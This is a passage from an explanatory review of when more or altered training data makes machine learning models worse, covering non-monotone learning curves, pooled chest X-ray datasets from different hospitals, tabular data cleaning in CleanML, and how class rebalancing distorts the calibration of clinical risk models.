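Error can also rise temporarily for a reason unrelated to the interpolation threshold. Loog and Viering give the example of estimating the probability that a fair coin lands heads, starting from the assumption that all probabilities are equally likely. The first estimate is 1/2, which is correct, and the expected logarithmic loss is 0.693. After one flip, the estimate moves to 1/3 or 2/3 and the expected loss rises to 0.752, but it returns to 0.693 in the long run. Any starting assumption or penalty that happens to suit the problem can cause a similar temporary rise.

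### Feature scaling helped some learners and harmed others

Features in a table often have different ranges, such as age in years and income in euros. Min-max scaling maps each feature to the range from 0 to 1, and standardisation gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Many learners are more accurate after scaling, so skipping this routine step might explain the rises in error.

Feature scaling did not fix non-monotone learning curves for most learners. The overall share of non-monotone curves was 11.1% without scaling, 11.2% with min-max scaling and 9.2% with standardisation. Part of the drop under standardisation occurred because two naive Bayes learners cannot take negative values and so produced no curves.

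Min-max scaling almost eliminated the problems in the ridge classifier's learning curves, while standardisation barely changed them. A likely reason is that the default penalty was fixed. A feature scaled to between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, compared with 1 for a standardised feature, so the same penalty shrinks its contribution more.

For the neural network, standardisation worked much better than min-max scaling. The peaks in the network's learning curves had little to do with the interpolation threshold, since they came at the same training sizes on different datasets. The network trains on small batches of rows, so if a batch holds 200 rows and the training set has 201, the last batch contains a single row. Updates from such tiny batches disturbed the training. Standardisation made the training robust enough that these peaks disappeared.

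Scaling worsened the curves of some other learners. With min-max scaling, nearest centroid dipped on 19.4% of datasets, up from 5.6%, and both kinds of scaling made Gaussian naive Bayes less monotone. Linear discriminant analysis hardly changed, because rescaling a feature cancels out in its formula. Scaling can still be worthwhile when it doesn't change the shape of the curve, and it clearly lowered the error of support vector machines.

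Scaling can also distort the learning curve. If someone computes the ranges or means from the whole dataset, a model trained on 16 rows also uses information from all the others. Yan and colleagues built the database both ways, scaling with the whole dataset and with the training rows alone. The choice made a significant difference at one or more training-set sizes for 12.3% of the min-max curves and 8.3% of the standardised ones. Only curves scaled using the training rows alone can show how much data to collect, because the later rows do not exist yet when someone has to decide.

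### Poor fits and premature comparisons

People often measure error on small training sets and fit a formula to predict it on larger ones. One formula that fits well in the database is a power law with an added offset d,

C(n) = a + b(n + d)^(−c).

With b and c positive, this curve can only fall. Yan and colleagues found that its typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone learning curves as for monotone ones, even on the points used for fitting. The fit tended to be worse for learning curves with larger rises, and two other common formulas did no better.

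A forecast for the linear regression with 1,000 features can be far too low. A power law with a floor of zero, drawn through the excess risks at 500 and 900 examples, predicts an excess risk of 0.16 at 990 examples, but the true value is 1.11.

Formulas of this kind often come from models in which knowledge only accumulates. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives learning curves from the chance that a learner has already met and mastered the next situation. With ten equally common situations and no forgetting, the chance of facing an unfamiliar one after t trials is 0.9^t, which always falls. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the curve can be a power law instead. Novikov also shows that quite different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so a good fit is weak evidence of why error is falling or whether it will keep falling.

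Comparing learners on small samples can mislead even when every learning curve is monotone, because two falling error curves may cross. With data on ten flats, a letting agent who always predicts the mean rent does better than one who fits a ten-parameter model, but with a hundred flats the model predicts better. Successive halving, a popular way to save computing time, trains all the candidates on a little data, drops the worst, trains the rest on more data and repeats. It may therefore drop a learner in the first round that would have done best with more data.

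Yan and colleagues tested successive halving on two groups of five learners, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always chose the best learner or the runner-up. In the second, it chose neither in about 80% of cases when it started from 16 rows. Starting from 59 rows narrowed the gap between the groups. Because the groups were selected by how often their curves crossed, the 80% shows how much harm crossing can do, not how often model selection goes wrong in general.

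### Default settings and unexplained causes

The main weakness of the database is that nobody tuned the learners. Yan and colleagues left tuning for later work because the published version had already taken 800,000 processor-hours. They argue that default settings are reasonable and widely used, which makes the results relevant to ordinary practice. But a well-chosen penalty removes peaking in linear regression, so many of the peaks might disappear with tuning.

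An earlier experiment suggests that tuning would not remove the dips. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) trained a least-squares classifier on two artificial problems, one that causes peaking and one that causes dipping, and on the MNIST handwritten digits. Choosing the ridge penalty on validation data removed every rise from the average curves for the peaking problem and the digits, but made no difference on the dipping problem. This fits the nearest-centroid example, where the fault lies in what the learner estimates rather than in how noisy the estimate is.

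The database also provides little evidence about large datasets, and it covers only classification. The percentages count significant rises of any size, so they do not show how much accuracy people lose by adding data. The causes of most dips are unknown. Before this work, nobody knew that the error rates of sigmoid support vector machines, naive Bayes or nearest-neighbour classifiers could behave this way. The rises occurred on almost all of the datasets, so a few unusual ones cannot explain them.

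### Learners that are monotone by design

Someone who cannot explain a rise in error can still avoid adopting the worse model. Viering and colleagues proposed a wrapper that works with any classifier. As each batch of data arrives, the wrapper sets part of it aside for validation, trains a new model on the rest and all earlier data, and compares the new model with the best previous one on the validation examples. It switches only if the new model is significantly better. It then adds the validation examples to the training data for the next round.

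The comparison uses McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where exactly one of the two models is right. If there are four such cases and the new model is right in all of them, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With five out of five, the probability falls to 3.1%, and the wrapper switches to the new model.

If the test wrongly favours a worse model with probability at most α, then the probability that error never rises over n rounds is at least (1 − α)^n. With α at 5%, this lower bound is only 13% over 40 rounds. Raising it to 95% requires an α of about 0.13%, so the wrapper switches models only on much stronger evidence.

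In practice the wrapper did far better than its guarantee. On the digits, the ordinary classifier got worse in 27% of rounds, and the wrapped one in fewer than 1%. Averaged over the whole learning curve, the wrapper lowered the error only from 42% to 41%, while a tuned penalty lowered it to 35%. On the peaking problem, the wrapper raised the average error from 19.8% to 20.8%, while tuning the penalty lowered it to 14.7%. The wrapper helped most on the dipping problem, where it cut the average error from 49% to 38%, while tuning left it at 49%.

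The wrapper slows learning. It can end up always returning the same model, which still counts as monotone. With small validation sets and a low α, it kept returning an old model because the test could not detect modest improvements. Larger validation sets fix this but leave fewer examples for the current round of training. Viering and Loog ask whether a monotone learner must always be slower. They cite a 2021 method by Mhammedi that needs no separate validation data and, by Mhammedi's argument, does not slow learning.

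Viering and colleagues' guarantee concerns a single run, while Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022) proved one about average error in *Monotone Learning*. They showed how to convert any classification learner into one whose expected error never rises when it gets another example, whatever the data distribution.

Held-out comparisons alone cannot achieve this. Suppose the old model has an error of 10% and the new one 20%. If the comparison picks the new model by mistake 1% of the time, the expected error rises to 10.1%. Bousquet and colleagues get around this by deliberately making the learner answer at random some of the time, and less often as the data grow. The improvement from less guessing offsets the risk of switching to a worse model.

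Their procedure handles data in blocks, each four times as large as the one before. With n examples in the final block, it guesses with probability 1/(2√n). Going from 64 to 256 examples lowers this probability from 1/16 to 1/32, a reduction of 1/32. The chance of adopting a worse model at that step is at most 1/32, so the average error cannot rise. If a two-class model appears to do worse than chance, the procedure first swaps the labels it predicts, because guessing would otherwise improve on it.

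The procedure can waste most of its data. It ignores examples that do not complete a block, and with m examples it is only guaranteed to have about the same error as the original learner has with some number between m/30 and m, plus an extra error that shrinks roughly as √(log m / m). With 30,000 examples, it might therefore be only as accurate as the original learner is with 1,000. The procedure is also slow to switch to a new model. For two classes, the new model's error must be about 17 percentage points lower than the old one's with 1,024 held-out examples, and about 2 points lower with 65,536.

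The result matters more for theory than for practice. In 1996 Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured that no monotone learner could approach the lowest possible error on every problem. Pestov disproved this for two classes in 2021, and Bousquet and colleagues extended the disproof to any finite number of classes. The question is still open for regression. The guarantees for single runs and for the average both assume that all examples, including the held-out ones, come from the distribution on which people will use the model.

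## Chest X-rays: adding data from a second hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and how often they see each disease, so records pooled to enlarge a training set rarely come from one distribution. Compton, Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects neural networks that detect disease in chest X-rays in *When More is Less* (2023). In 43% of their comparisons, adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the group of patients on which the network did worst.

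The images came from four public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (243,000 images), CheXpert from Stanford (192,000), ChestX-ray8 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH; 113,000), and PadChest from Spain (100,000). Each network predicted one of nine yes-or-no labels. Seven were findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, one meant any of those seven, and one meant no finding. Compton and colleagues used each hospital in turn as the base and paired it with each of the other three, which gave 108 comparisons across the nine labels. In each comparison, they trained one network on the base hospital alone and another on both hospitals, then tested both networks on held-out images from both. The two-hospital network therefore had more training data, which also resembled the test images more closely.

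For scoring, they split the test images into four groups: patients with and without the disease at one hospital, and the same at the other. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

worst-group accuracy = min P(prediction = y | hospital h, true label y), over both hospitals h and both labels y.

Only 1.3% of the NIH images are labeled as pneumonia, so a network that labels every NIH image negative is 98.7% accurate at that hospital, even though its worst-group accuracy is zero.

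Adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (44%). When Compton and colleagues cut the combined training set to the size of the base hospital's, it fell in 51%, so part of the benefit of a second hospital came from having more images. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for enlarged hearts and 16% for pneumonia, so many of these networks misclassified most of the patients in some group.

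### How the hospital becomes evidence of disease

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model. Here the pattern is which hospital the image came from.

Scanners and image processing leave traces in an X-ray that reveal which hospital it came from. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of an X-ray identified the right collection 73% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found that a network given whole images could identify the source almost perfectly. Networks trained only to detect disease pick up the same information. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of such networks, and it separated the hospitals almost perfectly,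 including hospitals absent from the networks' training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on disease.

When X-rays from two hospitals are pooled, a model can use the hospital an image came from to help predict disease, because disease rates differ between the two sets. In MIMIC-CXR, 6.8% of images are labelled with pneumonia, about five times the rate in the NIH images. Using the hospital lowers the training loss, so training encourages the model to do so. This cannot happen with images from only one hospital, because the source is the same for every image.

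In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 40% of A's patients have the disease but only 4% of B's. At both hospitals, a shadow appears on 80% of diseased lungs and 20% of healthy ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with shadow | 320 | 32 | 352 |
| Diseased, no shadow | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Healthy, with shadow | 120 | 192 | 312 |
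| Healthy, no shadow | 480 | 768 | 1,248 |
| Chance of disease given a shadow | 73% | 14% | 53% |
| Chance of disease given no shadow | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Suppose a model reports disease when its probability is above 50%. If it is trained on hospital A alone, it reports disease whenever it detects a shadow, and it is right for 80% of patients in every group at both hospitals. A model trained on both hospitals would do the same if it could not tell them apart, because a shadow means a 53% chance of disease when the hospitals are pooled. A model that can tell them apart never reports disease at B, because a shadow there means only a 14% chance of disease. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but the model misses all 40 diseased patients at B, so worst-group accuracy falls from 80% to zero.

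Lowering the cut-off does not solve the problem. An X-ray from B with a shadow and one from A without a shadow both get a probability of 14%, so no single cut-off can flag the first and clear the second. A separate cut-off for each hospital would work, but only at hospitals the developers had planned for. If B's disease rate stays at 4%, 14% is the correct risk for its patients with a shadow. It becomes wrong if that rate changes, or if the system is used at a third hospital that has B's type of scanner but a higher disease rate.

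Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had already found this pattern in real images. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained and tested at a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH, so pooling the data did little to help a network tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital.

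In a more controlled test, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied each hospital's pneumonia rate while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at a third hospital system, in Indiana, as on the combined test set from the first two. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the network scored higher on the combined test set than it had with equal rates, but its score in Indiana was significantly lower than its score on the combined set.

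Compton and colleagues' own networks mostly behaved as if they used the hospital to judge disease. Judging by the hospital alone gives the right answer for diseased patients where the disease is common and for healthy patients where it is rare, and the wrong answer for everyone else. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose among patients for whom this method gives the right answer and fell among the rest. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare could also do harm by making a network report disease less often at every hospital. Both explanations fit their finding that the damage tended to be greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the base hospital.

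However, differences in disease rates between hospitals do not alone determine whether extra data helps. Rates of enlarged hearts also varied widely, yet extra data almost always improved their detection, while it rarely helped with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network gains less from recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from, but they leave the cause open.

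### Balancing the disease rates

If unequal disease rates cause the problem, equalising them should help. Compton and colleagues removed healthy patients' images from the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. In the invented example, this means keeping B's 40 diseased patients and 60 of its 960 healthy ones.

Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had lowered it. In 33 of those 45, the balanced two-hospital network also beat the network trained on one hospital. In the other 14 of the 47 cases, leaving out the second hospital was still better. Across all 108 comparisons, the share in which adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy fell from 43% to 19%.

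Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped. Lost data is a likely reason, since matching the NIH pneumonia rate to that of MIMIC-CXR would leave only about 22,000 of the 113,000 NIH images. When Compton and colleagues kept the training set the same size, balancing hurt in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. Balancing helped most where the two hospitals' rates were furthest apart. Giving images different weights would equalise the rates without discarding any images, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

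Even when a disease is equally common at both hospitals, it can still be more common at one of them among images that look alike. Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result that balancing can fail for this reason when the hospital can't be fully determined from the image. Their evidence is suggestive. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the hospital was also hardest to predict from those networks' features (93% accuracy, against 99%).

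Adding healthy patients without balancing does not reliably weaken the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a simulation with tissue images in which one hospital supplied 90% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones. The simulation kept the number of positives at 100 and added negatives. Average accuracy across the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis first rose, because the network learned better features, but fell by the time there were 30 negatives for every positive.

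### Sample size against distribution shift

The X-ray networks had to work at both hospitals. Often, though, a hospital wants a model only for its own patients but has too few of them, so it borrows data from elsewhere. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between a larger sample, which reduces error, and distribution shift, the difference between the training data and the cases used to evaluate the model.

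Estimating a mean shows the trade exactly. Suppose a letting agent has n₁ rents from the home city and adds n₂ from another city, where the average rent differs by Δ. If rents in both cities have standard deviation σ, the squared error of the pooled mean is on average

(n₂Δ/(n₁ + n₂))² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂).

Without the second city it is σ²/n₁, so the extra rents help only if

Δ² < σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With σ = 200 euros, an agent who has 100 local rents and adds 300 from another city gains only if the two cities' mean rents differ by less than about 23 euros. An agent who has 4 local rents and adds 12 gains if the means differ by less than about 115 euros. Data from a second hospital can therefore help a hospital that has few X-rays of its own and harm one that has many.

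For more general models, Shen and colleagues adapt a known bound. Error on the target distribution is at most the error on the training distribution, plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions, plus a constant. Adding a source that is far enough from the target increases that distance. This explains how the added data could do harm, but because the bound is only an upper limit, it doesn't show that harm will occur.

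They tested the trade-off on census data, predicting people's income level in South Dakota. Adding 12,000 records from California to all 4,000 from South Dakota lowered accuracy in South Dakota by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five types of model. The fifth, a form of boosted trees, showed no significant drop. When they instead kept the mix at a quarter South Dakota and three quarters California from the start, accuracy rose steadily as they added data, which suggests that the change in the mix caused the drop. On a test set drawn from both states, the Californian records improved accuracy.

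The main experiments used records from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing. With logistic regression, adding data from one hospital (number 443 in the database) raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

### Choosing which source to add

Trying every combination of hospitals takes too many training runs, so Shen and colleagues proposed a rule that needs only a sample of records from each. They label the candidate hospital's records 1 and the home hospital's records 0, and fit a logistic regression to tell them apart. The candidate's score is the average predicted probability of label 1 across its own records. A score near 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish the hospitals, and a score near 1 means they differ greatly. The rule is to add the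 hospitals with the lowest scores. Scores from 100 records were nearly the same as scores from 2,000.

At hospital 199, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local data alone. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three most distant lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. Data from the closest three also worked best at hospital 443, though for one neural network even data from the most distant three helped slightly.

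This modestly supports the rule. The score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model transferred from one hospital to another, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race or death rates had no significant correlation with transfer, so the score was still the better guide. It would probably be less useful for the X-ray collections, because a classifier can identify the source of almost every image, so all the scores would be close to 1.

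A source that raises the AUC can also lower accuracy for some patients. Adding data from the three closest hospitals lowered accuracy for the worst-off racial group from 75% to 50% at hospital 199, but raised it from 58% to 83% at hospital 443. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied this further with the same 12 hospitals. They computed a version of the score for each racial group, but neither that score nor the number or share of the group's patients in the added data predicted whether the group's accuracy would rise. These null results are weak evidence for small groups. Hospital 199, for example, had 42 Black patients among 2,529, which implies about seven in a test set of 400.

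Tan and colleagues found that a better predictor was the gap between the share of a group predicted to die and the share that did. Sources that narrowed this gap tended to raise accuracy. But the two are related by definition, because accuracy cannot exceed one minus the gap. Measuring the gap also requires known outcomes for the group and a model already trained on the new source, and a developer who has both could measure accuracy directly. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) offers a coefficient for ranking sources before anyone collects outcomes from them. The coefficient relies on the assumption that each source differs from a common distribution by many small random changes, which may not be true of a hospital with an unusual scanner.

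### Where pooling hospitals helps

A model may perform poorly at hospitals whose data it wasn't trained on. When Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on PadChest alone, its AUC was 0.94 on new PadChest images but 0.65 on CheXpert and 0.58 on MIMIC-CXR.

The clearest recent evidence for pooling comes from heart surgery, where Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, predicted kidney injury after operations, training on 43,926 cases from 23 hospitals. On later patients, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.856, compared with 0.770 for models trained at single hospitals. A model that used several hospitals' data beat the local one at every hospital. The smallest hospitals gained most, consistent with the rent calculation, and the largest gained very little. Using data from four hospitals gave about half of the total improvement.

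These hospitals were also more alike than the X-ray collections. They all performed the same kind of surgery, and the middle half had injury rates between 24% and 34%. The most important input was a standard blood measurement, which probably contains less information about the hospital it came from than an X-ray does.

Pooling data often changes little when hospitals already have plenty of their own. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports only modest gains over models trained on a hospital's complete records, and the benefit was clearest where local data were limited. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, a model trained on data from two Dutch hospitals matched, at each hospital, the model trained only on that hospital's data. At a third hospital, its AUC was 5.4 percentage points below the local model's. The two single-hospital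 models did slightly worse there, at 6.0 and 6.8 points below.

Other recent results support Shen and colleagues' warning. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, training on data from all seven hospitals improved performance on average at both academic and community hospitals, but fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community-hospital data steadily worsened performance at the academic ones. *Enhanced Malignancy Prediction of Small Lung Nodules in Different Populations* found that a model trained on scans from two patient populations was less accurate on each than a model trained on that population alone. *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that models trained in the ordinary way to outline structures in medical images became less accurate on the original source as images from a new source were added.

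Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Cao and colleagues compared AUCs, which do not depend on a cut-off, and did not check whether predicted risks were right at each hospital. Their result therefore does not rule out the kind of harm that worst-group accuracy detects. In *ActiTect*, which screens for a sleep disorder using movement recordings, a model trained at several centres had about the same AUC on outside data as a single-centre model, but the multi-centre model had slightly lower balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on people with and without the disorder.

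## Cleaning and rebalancing tabular data

Cleaning a table changes the distribution of its rows, so it can make a model worse. *CleanML* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) measured how often this happens in ordinary classification tasks. Cleaning significantly improved the result in 35% of 1,204 comparisons, worsened it in 14% and made no significant difference in 51%.

### The CleanML comparisons

Li and colleagues collected 14 tables and studied five kinds of error: missing values, outliers, duplicate rows, inconsistent entries (such as "CA" and "California" in the same column) and wrong labels. They created most of the wrong labels by flipping 5% of the labels in one or both classes, but the other errors were real. They trained seven learners, from logistic regression to XGBoost, a form of boosted trees.

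For each combination of table, cleaning method and learner, the researchers split the rows at random 20 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and ran a paired t-test on the 20 pairs of scores. They calculated the statistics used for cleaning, such as means, from the training rows alone. Because they ran many tests, they used the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to 5%.

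The table gives results for fixed combinations of cleaning method and learner. The last column counts the results when Li and colleagues instead chose the method and learner with the best validation score.

| Error type | Comparisons | Better | No significant difference | Worse | Chosen on validation data: better / no difference / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% | 2 / 3 / 1 |
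| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% | 14 / 8 / 4 |
| Inconsistencies | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% | 2 / 6 / 0 |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% | 1 / 4 / 3 |

Most of the learners cannot use rows with missing values, so the comparison is between filling in those values (imputation) and deleting the rows. Results varied widely between tables. Imputation beat deletion in 86% of comparisons on US census data but made no significant difference in 88% of comparisons on Airbnb listings.

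These figures probably overstate the benefit of cleaning. To test the cleaning of training data, Li and colleagues trained one model on raw rows and one on cleaned rows, then tested both on cleaned rows. To test cleaning at the point of use, they trained a model on cleaned rows and tested it on both raw and cleaned rows. In each design, the model in the uncleaned case was tested on rows processed differently from its training rows. They did not compare a model trained and tested on raw data with one trained and tested on cleaned data, which is the choice most builders face.

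Choosing the method on validation data eliminated the harm from outlier cleaning, but cleaning duplicates still made the result worse in three of eight cases. These counts are too small for close comparison. One weakness was that the selection compared only cleaning methods, so leaving the data uncleaned was not an option. *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that includes uncleaned data among its baselines. It chooses the cleaning steps using a quarter of the training data held out for validation, refits on all the training data, and scores the result once on an untouched test set.

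Cleaning by hand did better than automatic cleaning where people could supply the correct value. When people filled the gaps in a table of baby products, or corrected the labels in a table called Clothing, the resulting models beat those trained after the best automatic cleaning. For inconsistencies, hand-written rules made no significant difference on any of three tables. These results cover only five tables. Among automatic methods, HoloClean, which infers missing values statistically, beat deletion in 38% of comparisons and lost in 33%. The simpler method of filling numerical gaps with the median and other gaps with the most common category beat deletion in 64% and lost in 5%.

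### How cleaning removes information or adds errors

Imputation can hide the fact that a value was missing, which may itself help to predict the outcome. Suppose a letting agent has records of 80 flats of 50 m² that rent for 800 euros and 20 flats of 150 m² that rent for 2,000. The owners of ten of the large flats left the area blank. If the agent fills the gaps with the most common area, 50 m², those ten become indistinguishable from the small flats, and the best prediction for a 50 m² flat rises to

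(80 × 800 + 10 × 2,000)/90 ≈ 933 euros.

That is 133 too high for the small flats and 1,067 too low for the ten large ones. Filling the gaps with the mean recorded area, about 61 m², is also wrong, but no other flat has that area, so a decision tree can learn that 61 m² means a rent of 2,000. A more elaborate method that gives each flat its own plausible area would conceal the gaps again. Adding a column that marks which values were missing, called a missingness indicator, avoids the problem.

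In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested whether more accurate imputation improves predictions. They removed 20% or 50% of the values from 19 tables and combined four imputation methods with three learners. They measured accuracy by R², the share of variance that predictions account for. When they removed values at random, which is the best case for imputation, more accurate imputation improved predictions only slightly. With XGBoost, raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.3, roughly the gap between the best and worst methods, raised the R² of the final predictions by about 0.0075.

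In experiments where larger values were more likely to be missing, more accurate imputation without an indicator marking the missing values made XGBoost and a neural network called SAINT less accurate on average, mainly because filling in the mean left the gaps recognisable. Adding the indicator generally helped, even when values were missing at random. *CleanML* showed that imputation usually matches or beats deleting incomplete rows, and these later results suggest that refining it is seldom worth the effort.

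Outlier cleaning can erase rare but genuine cases. One common rule flags any value that is below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the distance between them (the interquartile range). The rule flags 0.7% of correct values if a feature follows a normal distribution, and 4.8% if it follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, as incomes and prices often do. Li and colleagues replaced flagged values with a typical one, such as the mean. If an agent's flats rent for 200 euros plus 12 euros per square metre, replacing a genuine area of 250 m² with a typical 70 m² would lower the predicted rent from 3,200 euros to 1,040.

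Yet this rule improved results in 59% of the outlier comparisons and worsened them in 3%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers gained most, because a single extreme value can dominate the distance between two rows. Isolation forest, which flags rows that random splits quickly separate from the rest, was riskier, improving results in 34% of comparisons and worsening them in 19%. Flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean made little difference. Li and colleagues could not explain why the effect differed so much between tables, because nobody knew which flagged values were real errors.

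Automatic label repair can introduce more errors than it removes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a tool corrects 80% of them but also changes 5% of the 9,500 correct ones. It fixes 400 labels and makes 475 correct ones wrong, leaving 575 errors. To reduce the number of errors, it would have to change fewer than 4.2% of the correct labels.

Li and colleagues used cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. The 47% success rate in the table comes mostly from correcting test labels, which improved the score in 75% of comparisons without changing the model. Correcting training labels helped in 19% of comparisons and hurt in 22%. Only the Clothing dataset had real label errors, and correcting them made results worse in 9 of 14 comparisons. The errors in the other datasets were random flips, which are probably easier to detect than real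 mistakes because people tend to mislabel ambiguous cases.

Removing duplicates failed in a similar way. The ZeroER algorithm, which often mistook distinct rows for copies, made results worse in 34% of comparisons and better in 5%. Matching rows on a column that should be unique made results worse in 11% and better in 16%.

### Rebalancing rare outcomes

Many tables need no repair but contain few examples of the outcome to be predicted, such as a complication after surgery. A model can then be highly accurate without ever predicting that outcome, as with pneumonia in the NIH X-rays. A common response is to balance the two classes before training. Random undersampling discards some patients without the complication, and random oversampling duplicates some who have it. *SMOTE: Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) introduced a way to create artificial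 patients instead. SMOTE takes a patient with the complication, finds the most similar patients who also have it (usually five), and places a new patient at a random point on the line between the original patient and one of these neighbours.

People balance data because missing a rare event is often worse than raising a false alarm. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested how balancing affects clinical risk models. They simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients for training, between 3 and 24 predictors, and event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. In each situation they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regression with and without a ridge penalty, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients. Logistic regression predicts a probability p by modelling the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 −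 p).

Balancing did not help the models rank patients. In every situation, the median AUC without balancing was at least as high as with any of the three methods. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, especially when events were rare, because it discarded most of the data. With a 1% event rate and 2,500 patients, it left about 50 patients for training.

Balancing did much more damage to calibration, and the models greatly overestimated risk afterward. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the predictions.

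### The arithmetic of the distortion

Suppose 2% of patients have the event, so there are 49 patients without it for every one with it. Undersampling to equal numbers keeps one in 49 of the patients without the event. Among 1,000 similar patients with a true risk of 10%, 100 have the event and 900 do not. About 18.4 of the 900 remain after undersampling, so the event rate in this group becomes

100/(100 + 18.4) ≈ 84%.

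Undersampling multiplies the odds by 49 at every level of risk, and so does duplicating each patient with the event until there are 49 copies.

| True risk | Odds | Odds after balancing | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 2.58 | 72% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 5.44 | 84% |
| 30% | 0.429 | 21.0 | 95% |

To correct a prediction q from the balanced model, divide its odds by 49. In terms of probabilities,

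corrected risk = q/(q + 49(1 − q)),

which turns 84.5% back into 10%. For another event rate π balanced to 50%, the factor is (1 − π)/π. Since the correction keeps patients in the same order, it does not change the AUC. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from a stroke trial, it generally improved calibration and left discrimination, the ability to rank patients, the same.

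Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept of simulated models, which is the amount that must be added to a model's log odds to make its predicted risks right on average. With a 1% event rate, balancing multiplies the odds by 99, so the calibration intercept should be about −4.6, the negative of the natural logarithm of 99. The observed medians were close to this, at −4.5 or lower. Adjusting the models' intercepts on the original, unbalanced data almost always brought the calibration intercept back to near zero.

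Balancing can also hide a trade-off between treating patients unnecessarily and missing those who need treatment. A cut-off of 50% in the balanced model is equivalent to a cut-off of 2% in the original one. Someone who treats every patient above it accepts up to 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, perhaps without considering whether that is reasonable.

*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers applied such a correction, giving each death 124 times the weight of each survivor. This weighting should multiply the predicted odds by about 124, much as duplication does, so a true risk of 1% would appear as about 56%. The review notes that the developers' own calibration curves show the miscalibration.

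### Evidence from patient records and flexible learners

Logistic regression on simulated data is a narrow test, but later work supports most of the conclusions drawn from it. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained eight types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risks and outcomes coded as 0 or 1, generally got worse.

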